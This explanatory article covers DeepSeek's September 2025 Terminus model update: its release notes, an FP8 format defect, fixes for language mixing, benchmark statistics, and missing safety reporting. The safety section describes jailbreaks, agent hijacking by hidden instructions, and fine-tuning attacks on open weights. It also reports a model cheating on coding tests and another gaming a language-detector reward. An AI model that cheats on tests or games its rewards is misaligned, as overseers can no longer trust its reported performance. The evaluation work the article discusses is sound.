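# The DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus update and its model card (September 2025)

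## What DeepSeek published on 22 September 2025

DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 22 September 2025. It replaced DeepSeek-V3.1, released a month earlier. DeepSeek presented it as a maintenance update that kept the model's existing abilities, reduced unwanted mixing of Chinese and English in the output, and improved performance on coding and web-search tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp replaced it a week later. The Terminus release consisted of the model and four short texts.

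### The V3 line

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company led by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, publishes its models as open weights, so anyone can download a model's numerical parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. A checkpoint is a saved version of those parameters, and one model name can cover several checkpoints over time. The chip maker Nvidia, which offers Terminus on its own service, describes it on its *deepseek-ai / deepseek-v3.1-terminus* page as "an updated checkpoint of the DeepSeek-V3 family".

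That family began with V3, which reached DeepSeek's programming interface (API) on 26 December 2024, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log*. R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, followed on 20 January 2025. Developers build models like these in two broad stages, first training a base model to predict text and then post-training it to shape how it answers, reasons and uses tools. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 additional post-training, according to *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. The company then maintained both models for some months, updating V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May.

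V3.1, released on 21 August 2025, merged the two lines. The model writes out its reasoning before answering in thinking mode and answers directly in non-thinking mode. Developers switch between the modes by changing the chat template, the fixed layout of markers around each message. DeepSeek built V3.1 by training the V3 base model on another 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it could handle longer texts, and then post-training it. The V3.1 model card lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and a context length of up to 128,000 tokens.

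DeepSeek called V3.1 its first step toward the "agent era". An agent here is a model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line. DeepSeek names two in the Terminus documents, the Code Agent and the Search Agent. VentureBeat describes them as DeepSeek's own frameworks for using the model to write code and to find and combine information from the web.

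### Four short texts

The English release note (DeepSeek, 2025) is under a hundred words long. It has two bullet points on what improved, a chart of benchmark scores, a list of places where the model was available, a link to the weights and a line thanking users for their feedback. The Chinese note follows the same plan in about 400 characters. The API change log entry is about sixty words long and adds one practical detail, the model names that now pointed to Terminus.

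The four texts differ slightly on how thoroughly DeepSeek had fixed the language problem. Besides mixing languages, V3.1 sometimes produced stray characters. In the English note, which reads like a line written for social media, DeepSeek promised "no more random chars". In Chinese, the company wrote that it had eased (缓解) both problems, and in the change log and the model card it claimed only that they occurred less often. The weaker claim, made in three of the four texts, is the safer one to attribute to DeepSeek.

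The fourth text is the model card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe it. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, the model card is the README page. Model cards vary widely. The Terminus card has roughly 200 words of running text, a table and a citation, while DeepSeek (2026) produced a paginated card for the later V3.2 model, with sections on intended uses and training data. Some developers also publish a system card, a longer document that reports safety tests and safeguards, but DeepSeek issued none with Terminus.

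DeepSeek opens the card by saying that the update fixes problems with language consistency and agent performance and "maintains the model's original capabilities". A table then compares V3.1 with Terminus on 12 benchmarks, six without tools and six with them. Most of the notable gains are on the benchmarks with tools. The card has no notes on how DeepSeek ran the tests, whereas the V3.1 card had a few lines about this.

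Below the table, DeepSeek says it changed the search agent's template and tool set, and points to a sample file that shows the new format. V3.1 handled ordinary tool calls in non-thinking mode, but it had a separate format for searching while thinking, in which the model calls a user-supplied search tool, reads the results, and calls it again. The card does not list the changes, so anyone who had built a search agent around the August format had to compare the old and new files to find them.

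The model card's instructions for running Terminus mostly refer readers to two earlier repositories. Terminus has the same structure as V3, so DeepSeek directs readers to the V3 repository for general guidance. The V3.1 repository covers every chat template except the search agent's. The only new item is updated demonstration code.

The MIT licence covers both the repository and the weights, and allows commercial use, modification and redistribution with almost no conditions. Readers can send questions to a service e-mail address or post them on the repository's issue tracker. For citation, DeepSeek gives its December 2024 technical report on V3, as it did on the V3.1 card. That report predates Terminus by nine months, so it cannot describe how DeepSeek produced the update. The page now also shows usage snippets, download counts and an outside benchmark score, which Hugging Face adds around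 DeepSeek's text.

### The admitted defect

In the model card, DeepSeek admits only one fault in Terminus. The self_attn.o_proj parameters "do not conform to the UE8M0 FP8 scale data format", which DeepSeek calls a known issue and promises to correct in future releases.

FP8 stores each number in eight bits, which saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, but eight bits cover only a narrow range of values. The usual remedy is to divide the parameters into small blocks and store a scale factor with each one. The chip multiplies everything in the block by this factor to recover the true size. UE8M0 is a format for these scale factors. According to Colfax Research's *CUTLASS Tutorial*, UE8M0 uses all eight bits for an exponent, so a scale factor can only be a power of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. It can be 0.25 or 0.5, for example, but not 0.3.

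The restriction simplifies the hardware, because multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent. It is also part of the Open Compute Project's microscaling formats, an industry standard that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support in hardware. DeepSeek trained V3.1 with UE8M0 scales to be compatible with these formats, and in the V3.1 card it tells users to keep weights and activations (the intermediate values the model computes) in that format.

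In Terminus, one group of parameters, the o_proj matrices, broke the rule. These matrices combine the results at the end of each attention step, the operation in which the model draws on earlier parts of the text. If their scale factors are not powers of two, a chip or program that accepts only UE8M0 cannot use them without conversion. Converting them means rounding each scale to a power of two and recomputing the block's values to match, which can reduce precision slightly. Software for Nvidia's older Hopper chips can take scale factors as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the defect should make no difference there. DeepSeek gives no estimate of any effect on output quality, and nothing in its description suggests that the defect makes the model's answers worse.

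When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August, it said on WeChat that the UE8M0 format was designed for the coming generation of Chinese chips. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* describes the market frenzy that followed. Fortune (2025) took the remark as a signal of resilience against US export controls. DeepSeek did not name the chips or their makers, as Business Reporter pointed out, so nobody outside the company could check whether the Terminus defect affected them. A month after promoting the format, DeepSeek released a checkpoint that did not fully follow it, and disclosed this in a note near the bottom of the model card. The card for V3.2-Exp, published a week later, has no such note, so DeepSeek may have fixed the problem by then, though it did not announce a fix.

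### What changed for users

DeepSeek switched its app, website, mini program (a small app that runs inside a larger one) and API to Terminus at the same time. TechNode (2025) reported that the weights were available on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar Chinese platform.

On 22 September, DeepSeek switched both of its API model names, deepseek-chat (non-thinking mode) and deepseek-reasoner (thinking mode), from V3.1 to Terminus. As with earlier model changes, the names stayed the same, so programs that used them moved to the new model without any change to their code. The release notes mention no way to stay on V3.1 through the API, although its weights remained available for download. Anyone studying the API in those weeks therefore needs to record the date of each query, because the name alone does not identify the model.

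### Seven days as the default

On 29 September DeepSeek switched both names again, this time to V3.2-Exp. VentureBeat called Terminus "a short lived model". With the new model, the price per million tokens fell from $1.68 to $0.42 for output and from $0.56 to $0.28 for uncached input. DeepSeek kept Terminus on a temporary API until 15 October so that developers could compare the two models.

The 22 September texts do not explain the name "Terminus". On the product-listing site Product Hunt, Zuo, in *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus*, guessed from it that this was probably the final V3.1 model, and thought the update felt like a bugfix release. Vercel's *DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus* page, written by a company that resells access to the model, has a more flattering reading, "a mature, production-hardened iteration". DeepSeek's later usage fits Zuo's guess. In *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), the technical report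 on the successor, the company refers to Terminus as "the last version of DeepSeek-V3.1". (V3.1's card also mentions a "Terminus 1 framework", which is a tool for running one of the benchmarks. No DeepSeek document connects it with the model's name.)

That technical report also contains much of what the Terminus card left out. DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp from a base checkpoint of Terminus and made one change to the architecture, sparse attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In DeepSeek's sparse version, a small component that needs little compute first scores the earlier tokens, and the main model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. DeepSeek trained the model to do this with a short warm-up on 2.1 billion tokens, followed by training on 943.7 billion more. It could hardly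 have done all of that and post-training in the seven days between the two releases, so work on V3.2-Exp was probably well under way when Terminus came out.

DeepSeek reports that it used the same post-training pipeline, algorithm and data as for Terminus, to isolate the effect of sparse attention. It first trained a set of specialist models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The specialists covered mathematics, competitive programming, logical reasoning, agentic coding and agentic search. It then trained a single model on their outputs, together with material for writing and general questions. A final round of reinforcement learning combined reasoning, agent tasks and what DeepSeek calls human alignment. The score for the reasoning and agent tasks included a reward for language consistency, which DeepSeek had to balance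 against accuracy. This reward may have helped reduce language mixing in Terminus, but DeepSeek does not make that connection or say whether V3.1 was trained with the same reward.

The description does not fit Terminus perfectly. In it, the specialists start from the V3.2 base checkpoint, which can only be true of the successor. It also contrasts the single final round with the several rounds used for "previous DeepSeek models", a phrase that would normally include Terminus, even though the pipeline is supposed to be the same. The most natural reading is that Terminus went through an equivalent process from its own base. Hugging Face lists that base as V3.1-Base, the same one V3.1 used, which suggests that the September update changed only the post-training.

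DeepSeek judged the successor, V3.2-Exp, to be "on par" with Terminus. Of the 14 benchmarks in its table, V3.2-Exp scored higher on seven, lower on six and the same on one. Most of the gaps were small. One of the larger drops was on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, from 86.1 to 83.6. DeepSeek attributed this drop to shorter reasoning, noting that intermediate checkpoints that produced about as much text as Terminus closed the gap. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the December paper on the next full release, cites closely matched ratings for the two models on 10 November in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. It also cites an independent test of long documents on which V3.2-Exp scored four points higher.

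## The two repairs and the benchmark results

The first repair concerned language. The best-known stray character in V3.1's output was 极 (jí, "extreme"), which Zuo called "infamous" in the Product Hunt comment on the Terminus launch.

### The stray character

The character did the most harm in code. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that V3.1 in agent mode often put 极 into file paths, even during simple jobs such as adding functions to an existing file. A computer cannot find a file if its path contains an extra character, and the user marked the fault as making Cursor unusable. Another user opened a thread on V3.1's Hugging Face discussion pages to ask whether others had noticed the "extreme" problem.

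DeepSeek did not say what caused the fault, which may be older than V3.1. *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, by the user alexchenyu, describes the same character in a compressed copy of R1's May update, where it occasionally appeared in the middle of English text when the prompt was longer than about 50,000 tokens. The user suspected that the compression, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, had disrupted the mapping between the model's tokens and its vocabulary, so that a fragment of an English word came out as 极. That could explain the fault in a compressed copy, but it is a poor explanation for V3.1 if the official model had the same fault, as DeepSeek's promise to reduce "abnormal characters" suggests.

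The evidence that Terminus fixed the problem is weak. The Cursor user wrote that it did while asking Cursor to add the new model, so may have been repeating DeepSeek's announcement. DataFunTalk's *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro* includes an informal check in which 极 no longer appeared, but a handful of trials can easily miss an intermittent fault.

### Why reasoning models mix languages

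Language mixing is better understood, largely because DeepSeek had seen it before. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that the company trained from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, regardless of the language it reasoned in. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*, suggests that the cause might be the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English.

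For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language:

$$Reward_{language} = \frac{Num(Words_{target})}{Num(Words)}$$

A chain of 1,000 words with 950 in the target language therefore earns 0.95. DeepSeek added this number to the rest of the reward. During training, the model produced 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards became more likely. If all 16 were correct and properly formatted, their rewards differed only in language consistency, and dividing by the standard deviation turned even small differences into a strong training signal.

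DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward by training a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, once with the reward and once without. Consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find the output easier to read.

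There is reason to expect some loss from reducing language mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced mixing to the reinforcement learning stage that rewards correct answers. They gave several models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and in English. On the Chinese versions, DeepSeek's V3 switched language in 8.4% of its answers, R1 in 27.1%, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in 77.4%. On the English versions, the models almost never mixed languages. In another model, whose training the researchers could follow step by step, mixed-language answers tended to score higher than single-language answers to the same question, so training reinforced mixing.

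R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of answers, less often than R1, which fits poorly with DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues thought this might be because their test setting always selected the model's most likely next token.

They also blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English when it worked on the Chinese problems, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction raised its accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Mixing languages helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the effect of suppressing it in Terminus is hard to predict from another model.

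DeepSeek did not say how it made the repairs in Terminus. If it used the language consistency reward, it would have helped more with language mixing than with stray characters. A single 极 in a 2,000-word chain lowers that reward by 0.0005, which is usually smaller than the ordinary variation between answers. A broken file path that makes a coding task fail would reduce the model's total reward far more.

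The model card also gives no measure of language mixing before or after the update. Li and colleagues used several suitable measures, such as the share of answers containing a switch and the share of tokens outside the prompt's language. Both checkpoints are open, so anyone with enough hardware could run the comparison. A high score on the training reward would be weaker evidence, because models can learn to satisfy a crude language check. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model whose reward depended partly on a detector that produced a single result for the whole response. The model learned to include enough of the target language to pass, while much of its reasoning stayed in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's word count for R1 is more fine-grained and harder to game in this way.

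### The twelve scores

For the second repair, to agent performance, DeepSeek did publish numbers. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.1 | Terminus | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Without tools** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice knowledge across many subjects | 84.8 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology | 80.1 | 80.7 | +0.6 |
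| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions in many fields | 15.9 | 21.7 | +5.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming problems | 74.8 | 74.9 | +0.1 |
| Codeforces | Rating in programming contests | 2091 | 2046 | −45 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several programming languages | 76.3 | 76.1 | −0.2 |
| **With tools** | | | | |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts through many web searches | 30.0 | 38.5 | +8.5 |
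| BrowseComp-zh | The same on the Chinese-language web | 49.2 | 45.0 | −4.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about little-known facts | 93.4 | 96.8 | +3.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in existing software | 66.0 | 68.4 | +2.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in more programming languages | 54.5 | 57.8 | +3.3 |
| Terminal-bench | Completing tasks on a command line | 31.3 | 36.7 | +5.4 |

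Nine scores rise and three fall. The largest gain in points is on BrowseComp, but some coverage led with Humanity's Last Exam, where DataFunTalk reported a 36.48% improvement. That figure is relative to the starting score. The score rose 5.8 points from 15.9, and the percentage is large because the starting score was low. The error rate fell from 84.1% to 78.3%, a relative reduction of about 7%.

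### Which changes are too large for chance

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so two equally good models will rarely get the same score. The standard error gives the typical size of such chance differences. For two independent runs on *n* tasks, with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

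SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. V3.1's score of 66.0% corresponds to 330 solved tasks, and Terminus's 68.4% corresponds to 342, or 12 more. The formula gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.4-point gain. Two equally good models would differ by at least 2.4 points about four times in ten.

This calculation is somewhat too cautious. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the standard error depends on how often their results differed. Suppose Terminus solved 32 tasks that V3.1 failed, and V3.1 solved 20 that Terminus failed. The net gain is still 12 tasks, but the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, which makes the gain suggestive. If the counts were 22 and 10, the gain would pass the usual threshold of two standard errors. DeepSeek published only the totals, so readers can't do this calculation from the card.

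BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. If DeepSeek ran all of them, the 8.5-point gain is about four and a half times its standard error of 1.9 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Even with only 250 questions, the gain would have been about two standard errors.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions) and SimpleQA (over 4,000) are also well beyond chance if DeepSeek used most of the questions. Most of the other gains are not well beyond chance. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, according to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, so a rise of 0.6 points is about one more correct answer. Terminal-bench had about 80 tasks at the time, so a gain of 5.4 points is roughly four more tasks.

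The same caution applies to the scores that fell. The 4.2-point drop on the Chinese BrowseComp test may be noise, because the test has just 289 questions and the drop is about one standard error. The technology news site The Decoder took this drop and the solid gain on the English test as a sign of a trade-off between the English and Chinese web, but that reading depends on the drop being real.

### New weights and new search tools

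The 8.5-point gain is too large for chance, but it could have several causes. DeepSeek changed the search agent's template and tool set in the same release as the weights, and a search agent's score depends on all three. The template determines how the model receives instructions and earlier results, and the tools determine what it can find and read. For example, an agent that can open a whole page has more to work with than one that sees only a search engine's short extracts. The card doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek tested each checkpoint with its own template and tools. If it did, some or all of the gain could have come from the new setup.

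Tools can raise SimpleQA scores substantially. In the R1 supplement, DeepSeek reported 30.1 for R1 without search, while V3.1 scored 93.4 with tools. The two models differ in other ways, but most of that gap must come from V3.1's ability to look up answers. The further rise to 96.8 with Terminus could easily reflect better search software.

Separating the causes would take four BrowseComp runs, one for each pairing of the old or new weights with the old or new template and tools. DeepSeek published no such comparison, so for now the fair reading is that the updated search agent as a whole did better on English-language browsing.

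DeepSeek reported no change to the code agent's template, but the language repair may account for some of the improvement on SWE-bench and Terminal-bench. V3.1 had been putting stray characters into file paths, and a single one can make an otherwise correct solution fail. If fixing this raised the scores, the two repairs overlap, and part of the gain in agent performance came without any improvement in planning or programming.

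The search-agent problem does not affect the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, because the model answered without tools. If DeepSeek tested both checkpoints in the same way, this gain is the strongest sign in the table that the new weights themselves were better at something.

### Independent scores

Outside tests mostly agree with DeepSeek's scores on knowledge and science questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own benchmarks, scored Terminus in thinking mode at 85.1% on MMLU-Pro and 79.2% on GPQA-Diamond, according to the aggregator page *deepseek Models*. DeepSeek reported 85.0% and 80.7%. Epoch AI, a research institute that compared developers' scores with its own runs, also came close to DeepSeek's earlier GPQA-Diamond result for R1, measuring 71.7% where DeepSeek had reported 71.5%.

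Hugging Face now displays a GPQA-Diamond score of 74.24 beside the model card, which reports 80.7. The entry does not state the mode, but the lower score looks like a non-thinking result. DeepSeek had reported 74.9 for V3.1 in non-thinking mode and 80.1 in thinking mode. For Terminus, another aggregator's page, *DeepSeek: DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus*, repeats an Artificial Analysis score of 75.1, apparently from a run without reasoning. A score of 74.24% corresponds to 147 correct answers out of 198, which fits a single pass through the test and carries a standard error of about 3 points. Unless whoever submitted the score confirms that the model was in thinking mode, the gap of more than six points is not evidence that DeepSeek overstated its result.

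Humanity's Last Exam is the exception. Artificial Analysis measured 15.2% for Terminus in thinking mode, well below DeepSeek's 21.7% and slightly below DeepSeek's figure for the older V3.1. A 6.5-point gap is too large to plausibly be chance on a test of this size, so the two evaluations must have differed in their questions, settings or grading. Disproving the gain would require a V3.1 score under the same conditions as Artificial Analysis's test, but only DeepSeek's own testing supports the 36% improvement.

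DeepSeek has since reported much higher scores, including 90.9 on GPQA-Diamond and a Codeforces rating of 3471 for V4.1-Flash in September 2026, and 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam for its October update.

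## What the documents said and left out about safety

DeepSeek published no safety information with Terminus, whether in the model card, the release notes or the change log. The model card gives no results on harmful requests, on jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse) or on agent hijacking, where an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads during a task. It reports no tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes no safeguards. It also lists no intended or prohibited uses, mentions no outside testing, and offers no safety advice to people who run the weights themselves.

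DeepSeek may still have tested the model and kept the results to itself. Readers of the documents can't tell.

### Two cards from the month before

In August 2025, two American companies published cards for releases that partly resemble Terminus. Anthropic's card covered Claude Opus 4.1, also an incremental update, and OpenAI's covered the gpt-oss models, which also have open weights.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains why the company's policy did not require new capability tests for Opus 4.1. The policy requires a full assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which means either a fourfold increase in effective compute, as judged by tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic still ran a shorter set of tests and published 22 pages on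 them.

Results improved slightly on some tests and worsened slightly on others. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. In 1,160 simulated conversations, cooperation with extreme misuse fell by about a quarter. But on coding problems that encourage cheating, the detected rate rose from 9% to 12%. Anthropic reported only that the two models were about equally susceptible to hijacking, without giving figures, and it commissioned no new testing by outside government partners.

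OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a problem specific to open weights. After release, attackers can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) to remove its refusals, and OpenAI can neither add protections nor withdraw access. OpenAI therefore simulated such an attack by fine-tuning the larger model for biological and chemical tasks and for cyberattacks. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned version.

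| Subject | Terminus | Claude Opus 4.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Nothing | Refusal rates, compared with Opus 4 | Tests of disallowed content |
| Jailbreaks | Nothing | No separate section | Separate tests |
| Agent hijacking | Nothing | "Very similar" to Opus 4, no figures | Tests of which instructions take priority |
| Dangerous capabilities | Nothing | Automated tests in biology, cyber and autonomy | Tests before and after hostile fine-tuning |
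| Safeguards | Nothing | Training, detection and monitoring | Refusal training and data filtering |
| Permitted uses | Only the MIT licence | Usage policy | Usage policy |
| Outside testing | Nothing | None new; refers to tests of Opus 4 | Outside experts' reviews and tests |
| Advice for people running the weights | Nothing | Not applicable | Some will need extra safeguards |

The comparison has limits. Anthropic does not release its weights, and gpt-oss was a new model family, which calls for more documentation than an update released a month after its predecessor. The blogger thezvi also criticized Meta along with DeepSeek, writing in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that when they release open weights, neither stops "to ask in any way visible to us" what malicious fine-tuning could do. Still, the Opus 4.1 addendum shows that a developer can quickly check a minor update with automated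 tests and publish the results.

### DeepSeek's other statements that September

DeepSeek did discuss safety elsewhere that month. *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a public explanation of how the company's models work, is undated but apparently appeared on 1 September 2025. In it, DeepSeek says that it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its training data and uses "specialized safety data" in post-training. It also says that it assesses its models' safety and carries out red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

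The document contains no results, and DeepSeek does not say which models it tested or how. It lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as misuse risks, but not cyberattacks or weapons. DeepSeek also claims to publish "comprehensive technical reports for each model". When it released Terminus three weeks later, it cited the V3 report of December 2024, so the claim was wrong for this model at release.

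The other, far more substantial statement is an eleven-page safety report in the supplement to the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. *Nature* published the paper on 17 September, five days before Terminus. The safety report gives separate results for R1 and V3, each with and without DeepSeek's own filter. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models.

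### The filter and the model without it

DeepSeek calls the filter its risk control system. After each round of conversation, the system checks the user's query against a list of keywords common in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the query and the answer to DeepSeek-V3 with a review prompt containing 11 safety standards. These include standards on illegal activity, self-harm, privacy and compliance with local law. V3 writes a short analysis and lists any standards the answer breaks, and the system uses this review to decide whether to retract the exchange. Because the keyword check covers only the query, a harmful answer could pass without review if the query contains none of the keywords.

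The filter makes a large difference. Safer models score higher on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. DeepSeek's in-house test has 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. For the jailbreak test, the company combined such questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| Test (%) | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | V3 with filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
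| HarmBench safety score | 35.0 | 89.3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Unsafe answers, in-house questions | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | 85.9 | 4.3 | 36.4 | 2.3 |

Much of the improvement comes from refusing more often. With the filter, R1 refused 27.3% of the in-house questions, up from 5.6%, and 87.3% under jailbreaks. DeepSeek counted automatic refusals as safe on HarmBench. It also notes that other companies' scores include any filters they use, so R1's score with its filter is the fair one to compare with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 83.3 or GPT-4o's 72.7.

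DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to requests for copyrighted material. For example, R1 supplied the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, which counts as unsafe. DeepSeek says R1 was consistently strong in other categories.

Copyright can explain only part of the shortfall. HarmBench has 400 text prompts, and 100 of them concern copyright. If DeepSeek used the full set, failing every copyright prompt would lower R1's score by 25 points, but R1 alone scored 65 points below perfect. The other 40 points correspond to 160 unsafe responses among the 300 remaining prompts. Some of the unsafe material was in the model's written reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, R1's score rose to 58.0, which still leaves at least 17 points that copyright can't explain.

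For anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model, the relevant columns are those without the filter, because the filter runs on DeepSeek's servers and is not part of the weights. A company that runs Terminus on its own machines has no filter unless it builds one, and the MIT licence does not require it to. In the R1 supplement, DeepSeek advised developers who deploy R1 to add a similar system. The Terminus card omits this advice, which would have fit in one sentence.

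None of these percentages can substitute for test results from Terminus itself, because its post-training differed from that of R1 and V3, and it may be safer or less safe than either. The R1 report also doesn't cover agent hijacking or dangerous capabilities such as weapons development. Its tests concern chatbot responses, but DeepSeek was promoting Terminus for its abilities as an agent.

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to fill gaps in safety documentation, since they can test a model without the developer's permission. Eight days after the Terminus release, NIST, the US standards institute, reported security shortcomings in earlier DeepSeek models.

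### Does a minor update need a new safety report?

DeepSeek has not publicly defended the omission, but it could reasonably do so. Terminus was a bug-fix release that came a month after V3.1, and developers can't write a full safety report for every patch. Anthropic's policy reflects the same principle. This defence holds only if an adequate report on the previous version exists, the update did not change behaviour relevant to safety, and the developer has checked this or has good reason to believe it.

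The biggest problem is that readers who wanted to treat Terminus as V3.1 with small changes had no V3.1 safety results to use as a baseline. DeepSeek had reported on R1 and the original V3, but not on V3.1, which had new post-training. Anthropic, by contrast, could refer readers to a long system card for Opus 4, published in May.

The update also probably changed something relevant to hijacking. DeepSeek advertised better agent performance and gave the search agent a new template and tools, which affect how outside text, and any attack hidden in it, reaches the model. An agent that reads more web pages will encounter more hostile text, and one that completes more tasks can do more damage if it obeys that text. The update could equally have made hijacking harder, for example if the new template separated instructions from search results more clearly, and DeepSeek's documents don't show which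 happened.

The Opus 4.1 results are a reason to check small updates rather than assume they leave behaviour unchanged. Anthropic expected little change and mostly found little, but it learned only through testing that misuse had become less frequent and cheating on some coding tasks slightly more frequent.

The defence works better for deliberate misuse, because the V3.1 weights were already public and someone who wanted to misuse a DeepSeek model gained little from a version with similar scores on most benchmarks. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models. But the defence doesn't apply to hijacking, where the victims are ordinary users. DeepSeek moved its API users to Terminus automatically, so they took on any new weakness without choosing to. A page comparing V3.1 and Terminus on refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking would have been enough for this release,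 without a full system card.

### What the law required

DeepSeek probably had no legal duty to publish such a page. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not require developers to publish test results, and they are aimed more at services offered to the public in mainland China than at weights offered for download. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. From 1 September 2025 they also had to label AI-generated content, which may explain the timing of DeepSeek's disclosure.

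The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the technical documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also carry out adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 and 0.84 trillion more for V3.1, that gives

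$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.64 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}$$

This is about a third of the threshold. Post-training would have had to use nearly twice as much computation as all the earlier training to reach it. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and DeepSeek could argue that this includes Terminus because it is a further-trained version of V3.

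### Stanford's transparency score

Voluntary standards are more demanding. In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published its annual transparency index, which gives developers one point or none on each of 100 indicators and scored DeepSeek on its R1 model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company credit for its change log and for a list of risks, drawn partly from the September disclosure. It gives no credit for evaluating risks, disclosing outside testing before release, or setting thresholds for unacceptable risk.

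The scorers explain the zero for risk evaluation by writing that "No information is provided about risk evaluations", yet elsewhere in the same report they cite the *Nature* supplement, which contains pages of such evaluations. The criterion is a better explanation. It requires a developer to test for risks before release and publish the results "concurrent with release". R1 came out in January 2025 and the safety report in September, with some of its benchmark results recorded in April. The report was too late for anyone who had to decide in January whether to deploy the model. Terminus would also fail the criterion, because DeepSeek published no risk evaluation results for it.

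### DeepSeek's later documents

The documentation grew after Terminus, but mostly on subjects other than safety. The December 2025 paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* has sections on architecture, reinforcement learning, tool use and benchmark results, but none on safety. In the accompanying release note, DeepSeek (2025) promoted the model's reasoning and its gold-medal results in mathematics and programming competitions.

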